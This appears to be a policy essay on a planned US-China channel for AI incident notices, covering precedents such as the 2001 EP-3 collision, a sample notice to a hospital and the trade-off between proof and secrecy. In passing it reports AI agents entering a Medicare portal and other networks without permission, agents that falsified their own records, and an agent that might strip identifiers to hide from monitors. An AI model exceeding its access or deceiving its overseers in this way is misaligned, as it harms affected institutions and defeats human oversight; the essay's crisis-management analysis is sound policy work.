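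Xi then paid a state visit to Washington, and both governments announced the channel at the end of the visit. The White House announced it in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which The Korea Times quotes in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua published the Chinese text in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

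| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

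The two texts probably mean the same thing, because Trump uses the new term for AI in general. He thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. But an official who wanted to avoid sending a notice could argue that an ordinary agent is not superintelligent. The agent that entered the Medicare portal, for example, was only looking up statistics on medicines. The governments could prevent this argument by listing the kinds of event that require a notice, whatever model was involved.

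In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, and warned against illusions about their differences. Six days after the speech, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced American chips. China objected and threatened countermeasures.

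Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen that week. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for closer communication on AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The two leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for US–China relations as a whole. The account does not mention the incident channel.

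BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement, but nothing in the Chinese account supports the phrase "minimum guardrails." The White House had not yet released its own account, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December.

### What nobody has published

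The two governments have agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the announcement, pointed out that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share. The later statements from Bessent and Xi did not provide these details.

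| Question | What the two governments have said publicly |
|---|---|
| Which incidents require a notice? | Bessent has spoken of "serious" ones; neither text sets a threshold |
| Who will staff the channel? | Nothing |
| What must the receiver do after an alert? | Nothing |
| How do companies report into it? | Nothing |

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the two governments could agree on a threshold for telling each other about incidents only after each had a domestic system requiring the big AI companies to report serious ones. The American state laws that now require reports mostly concern deaths and enormous losses, so Washington might never learn that an AI agent had strayed into a Chinese ministry's systems.

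The channel depends heavily on what happens before anyone uses it, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a developer has a 50% chance of noticing its stray agent in time and an 80% chance of then promptly telling its own government. That government has an 80% chance of passing the news on, and the receiving office has a 90% chance of getting it to the people who decide on retaliation. All four steps succeed about 29% of the time. Making the last two steps flawless would raise that to only 40%, while raising the developer's chance of noticing to 90% would raise it to 52%.

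This also affects how a government should interpret silence. Silence is strong evidence of hostility only if innocent intruders usually send a notice. A government that has just signed an agreement on incident notices may well expect to receive them, and so be far too confident that an unexplained intruder is hostile. The two sides could reduce this danger by telling each other what their companies do and don't have to report.

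### Who expects it to work

Those who welcome the channel mostly have modest hopes for it. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told ABC News (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026) that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability last. Triolo thought an incident channel could remain useful when tensions rise. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University said the easiest first step was for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks.

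Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could allow. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. McGuire still saw some value in dialogue as a way to build confidence. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports.

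The two countries first tried such a channel in May 2024, when American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first government talks on AI. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI between them up to that point, and says the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of government in Washington. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) described the channel's results as modest.

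The two sides may also want different things from the talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* argues that China treated the Geneva dialogue mainly as a way to stabilise the relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, while the United States treated it as specialised risk management. If that is still true, China could suspend the channel whenever relations deteriorate, which is when the two governments would most need it. In August 2022, China cancelled several sets of military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two militaries resumed high-level contact only at the end of 2023.

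### Calls that went unanswered

On 1 April 2001 a US Navy EP-3 surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided about 110 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan. The fighter's pilot died, and the damaged American plane, with 24 people on board, landed on Hainan without permission. By American accounts, diplomats in Beijing kept phoning Chinese officials who did not take their calls. The ambassador, Joseph Prueher, got his first meeting about 12 hours after the collision.

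Each government then blamed the other's pilot. China held the crew for 11 days, until the United States sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and "very sorry" that its plane had entered Chinese airspace and landed without clearance. Beijing presented this at home as an apology, and Washington said it was not one. The letter's ambiguity helped because each side could read it the way it needed to. Similar ambiguity would be dangerous in a notice about an AI agent, because the receiver has to decide whether an attack is still under way.

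China issued an incident notice about its balloon in 2023, but only after the Pentagon revealed on 2 February that it was tracking the balloon over the United States. The next day, China's foreign ministry expressed regret and said that a civilian airship used mainly for weather research had blown off course. American officials, who had followed the balloon since late January, were sure that it was for surveillance.

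An American fighter shot the balloon down the next day. Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, on a secure line, and China refused. Its defence ministry later said that shooting down the balloon had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

A government may refuse a call because its officials don't yet know what happened. In a system like China's, they also can't safely say anything until the leadership has settled on a position. In June 2023 Biden said that Xi had not known where the balloon was. If he was right, Wei might have had little to tell Austin beyond what the foreign ministry had already said. Refusing is also a fairly credible way to show anger, because the government gives up a chance to learn something.

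Chinese officials also object to the links themselves. Former American officials say Chinese officials have compared crisis hotlines to a seat belt that encourages a driver to speed. If the United States can always phone to explain an incident, it can fly closer to China's coast at less risk. Li Shangfu, Wei's successor, told a conference in Singapore in June 2023 that the best way to prevent incidents was for foreign ships and aircraft to stay away.

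This argument is reasonable for patrols, which Washington chooses to send and could stop. It applies less to an agent that nobody sent, but a developer may still run its tests less carefully if it can have its government settle the resulting dispute. Making the developer pay for the damage and for an outside inspection would help prevent this carelessness.

Some calls between American and Chinese military leaders have got through. On 30 October 2020 General Mark Milley, America's top military officer, phoned his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, because intelligence suggested that China feared an American attack around the presidential election. Milley told him that no attack was coming. The two spoke again on 8 January 2021, two days after a crowd stormed the US Capitol. Milley later defended both calls to the Senate.

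Milley was calling about a fear, before anyone had died or either government had publicly accused the other. In 2001 and 2023, the Americans called after a death or a public accusation. Four calls are far too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a notice is more likely to be answered if it arrives before the story is public and the recipient doesn't need political permission to respond.

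### From the alert to the last correction

If an American developer finds that its agent has entered a Shanghai hospital's computer systems, it first has to know whether the incident calls for a notice. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts a hospital down. Triolo thinks unauthorised access by an autonomous agent is a likely trigger. The Medicare breach, in which nobody was hurt, would have met Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. Access is the better trigger for preventing a misreading, since even a harmless intrusion can look like espionage.

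But an access rule would produce a lot of notices, as OpenAI's review of its old records did. The two offices could require immediate alerts for incidents involving government networks, hospitals and power companies, and put the rest in a weekly list. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, says news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

The victim should be able to start the procedure too. A channel that carried only notices from the culprit's side would have been useless until OpenAI found the Medicare breach in its own records. If a Chinese hospital found the intruder first, its government could send the times and server addresses to Washington, which would ask American developers to search their logs. Once OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence like this, they worked out what had happened in a day. The drawback is that an enquiry would alert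 a hostile intruder that it had been found. Such requests have a precedent. In 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that each country would answer the other's requests for information about malicious cyber activity.

When the alert arrives, the receiving office has to confirm that it is genuine. A dedicated link with regular test messages, like the Washington–Moscow hotline, would provide most of that assurance. For an urgent notice, the office should also call back on a second line, using a number it already has. These checks would prove only that the other government sent the notice, not that its contents were true.

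The first message should go out within hours and cover what the sender knows, what it doesn't know, and when it will write again. The receiver should acknowledge it in two stages. First, a duty officer could confirm within minutes that the message has arrived, using a fixed form that expresses no view about it. The receiver would then confirm that the message has reached the people who could order retaliation. China's officials would be more likely to send the first confirmation during a crisis if both governments had agreed beforehand that it conceded nothing.

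Specialists would then compare logs and agree on how to remove whatever the agent had left behind, which would go faster if they already knew each other. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends frequent meetings between technical experts from the two governments, with no bargaining, so that neither side has to give something up to get information. The governments would handle disputes over chip exports through other channels.

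Each statement in the first message needs a number, so that a correction can refer to the one it replaces. The two offices would close the case by signing a short record of what they agree happened and what they still dispute. Even if they never agree on intent, they should record that the agent has stopped and that neither side expects further action, because an incident that is never formally closed can come back as a grievance in the next crisis.

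### A sample notice

The notice below uses the hospital from the earlier example, with invented details. Times are in UTC.

| Field | Sample text | Cheap talk or checkable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sender | Notice 14, from the US office to the Chinese office, 6 March, 09:20 | Checkable, by calling back on a second line |
| 2. Event | An AI agent run by a US company entered your hospital's network without permission at 02:10 on 5 March | Checkable against the hospital's logs |
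| 3. Origin | It used the three server addresses attached | Checkable against the hospital's logs |
| 4. Actions | It copied 212 files, tried about 400 passwords and slowed the system that schedules operations | Partly checkable; the hospital can't rule out further actions |
| 5. Intent | It was taking a software test, and nobody told it to enter the hospital | Cheap talk until investigators see the test records |
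| 6. Government role | No US agency ordered this test or knew about it | Cheap talk |
| 7. Status | The company stopped the agent at 08:40 today and has deleted nothing | Partly checkable; traffic from the three addresses should have ended |
| 8. Records | The digital fingerprint of the company's full log is attached | Checkable once the company shows the log |
| 9. Unknown | We do not know whether it copied patient records or left a program behind; assume that it did both | Cheap talk, but safe to act on |
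| 10. Advice | Change all staff passwords and use paper lists for today's operations | The hospital should judge this for itself |
| 11. Next message | By 21:20 today, even if we have learned nothing more | Checkable by waiting |

The fingerprint in field 8 is a short code that a standard formula computes from the log. If the company later changed even one character of the log, the code would no longer match. The company can therefore commit to one version of events on the first day without revealing any of it. The fingerprint doesn't show that the log was accurate to begin with, which matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had falsified some of their own records.

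A hostile intruder could fill in fields 2 to 4 as accurately as an innocent sender, because it also knows when it broke in, which servers it used and how many files it copied. Accurate entries help the hospital clean up and show that the sender is well informed, but they do little to show that the sender is innocent. The hospital should become less suspicious mainly because of evidence about the test, which an attacker would have to fabricate.

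A state could still disguise an attack as a test and prepare the records in advance. This would be harder if developers routinely gave an outside auditor the fingerprints of their test records, say every hour, because the auditor would then hold evidence from before the intrusion. China would also have to trust the auditor, and it might not trust an American firm.

### What checkable detail gives away

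The full log would be the most convincing evidence the company could send, and also the most dangerous. It would contain each command the agent used to get in, which amounts to instructions for breaking into other hospitals with the same software. It would also show China's government what an unreleased American model can do. The hospital takes a risk too, because confirming which traces it has found reveals what its defences can and can't detect. Triolo expects an incident channel's durability to depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

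The company can disclose information in stages. In the earlier calculation, the receiver initially saw a 10% chance that its neighbour was hostile, and a plain notice was enough to prevent retaliation. Between rivals, that initial estimate might be 40%. The table keeps the other assumptions and adds a middle option, an extract from the log that a hostile sender could convincingly fake 10% of the time.

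| What the sender provides | A hostile sender could supply it | Belief in hostility afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A plain notice | 20% of the time | 81% |
| A notice with an extract from the log | 10% of the time | 68% |
| A notice with the full records | 2% of the time | 29% |

Retaliation looked worthwhile above 75%, so the plain notice fails and the extract narrowly succeeds. It is probably sensible to send the fingerprint and the part of the log that covers the hospital's own network, then offer more if the receiver is still unconvinced. A few named experts from both countries could read the rest of the log in a room where they can't copy it.

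The flaw that let the agent in is one secret worth disclosing immediately, because the hospital needs to know about it to close it. An innocent company loses little by describing the flaw, while a government that hoped to use it against other hospitals would lose the means to do so. Disclosure is therefore a costly signal, though much less so if the hospital has already found the flaw.

### Earlier proposals

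In *AI and International Stability* (2021), the American defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. They modelled it on the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea and had military drones and uncrewed ships in mind. The agreement would set rules for how these machines behave near other countries' forces and make it easier to judge how far humans had intended a machine's actions.

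The naval model suits ships better than software agents. Captains whose ships come too close can see each other's flags and signal by radio, whereas the hospital sees only traffic from an unfamiliar server. Developers could have each agent attach an identifier to its requests. That would help with agents that stray by accident, but an agent trying to hide from its own monitors might remove the identifier. Rules of conduct could still put hospitals and similar networks off limits, which the planned channel does not do.

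In January 2023, OpenAI and a research group at the University of California, Berkeley held a workshop on confidence-building measures for AI. The proceedings (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) cover crisis hotlines, incident sharing, published descriptions of models, labels for AI-generated content, joint exercises and shared tests. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods overlaps with the shared tests. Joint exercises would probably add the most to an incident channel, because the two offices could practise with an invented notice and find problems such as an inbox that nobody checks on Sundays. However, the measures depend on companies' goodwill, and OpenAI was later slow to tell Australia about the Medicare breach.

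CATALINK, a project of the American non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, would give leaders a simple, secure device for text messages and a network built to keep working when ordinary communications fail. It is meant for many countries. In 1995, a system like that would have been open to Norway, which the agreements between Washington and Moscow left out. It would also be useful if a runaway agent disrupted the networks that normally carry government messages.

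But the lines worked in 2001 and 2023, and China chose not to answer. *Before the first AI crisis*, by three members of the institute's staff (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. A weekly list of minor incidents would be one way to form that habit, because the duty officers would deal with each other every week on matters too small for either government to make a point by refusing to discuss them.
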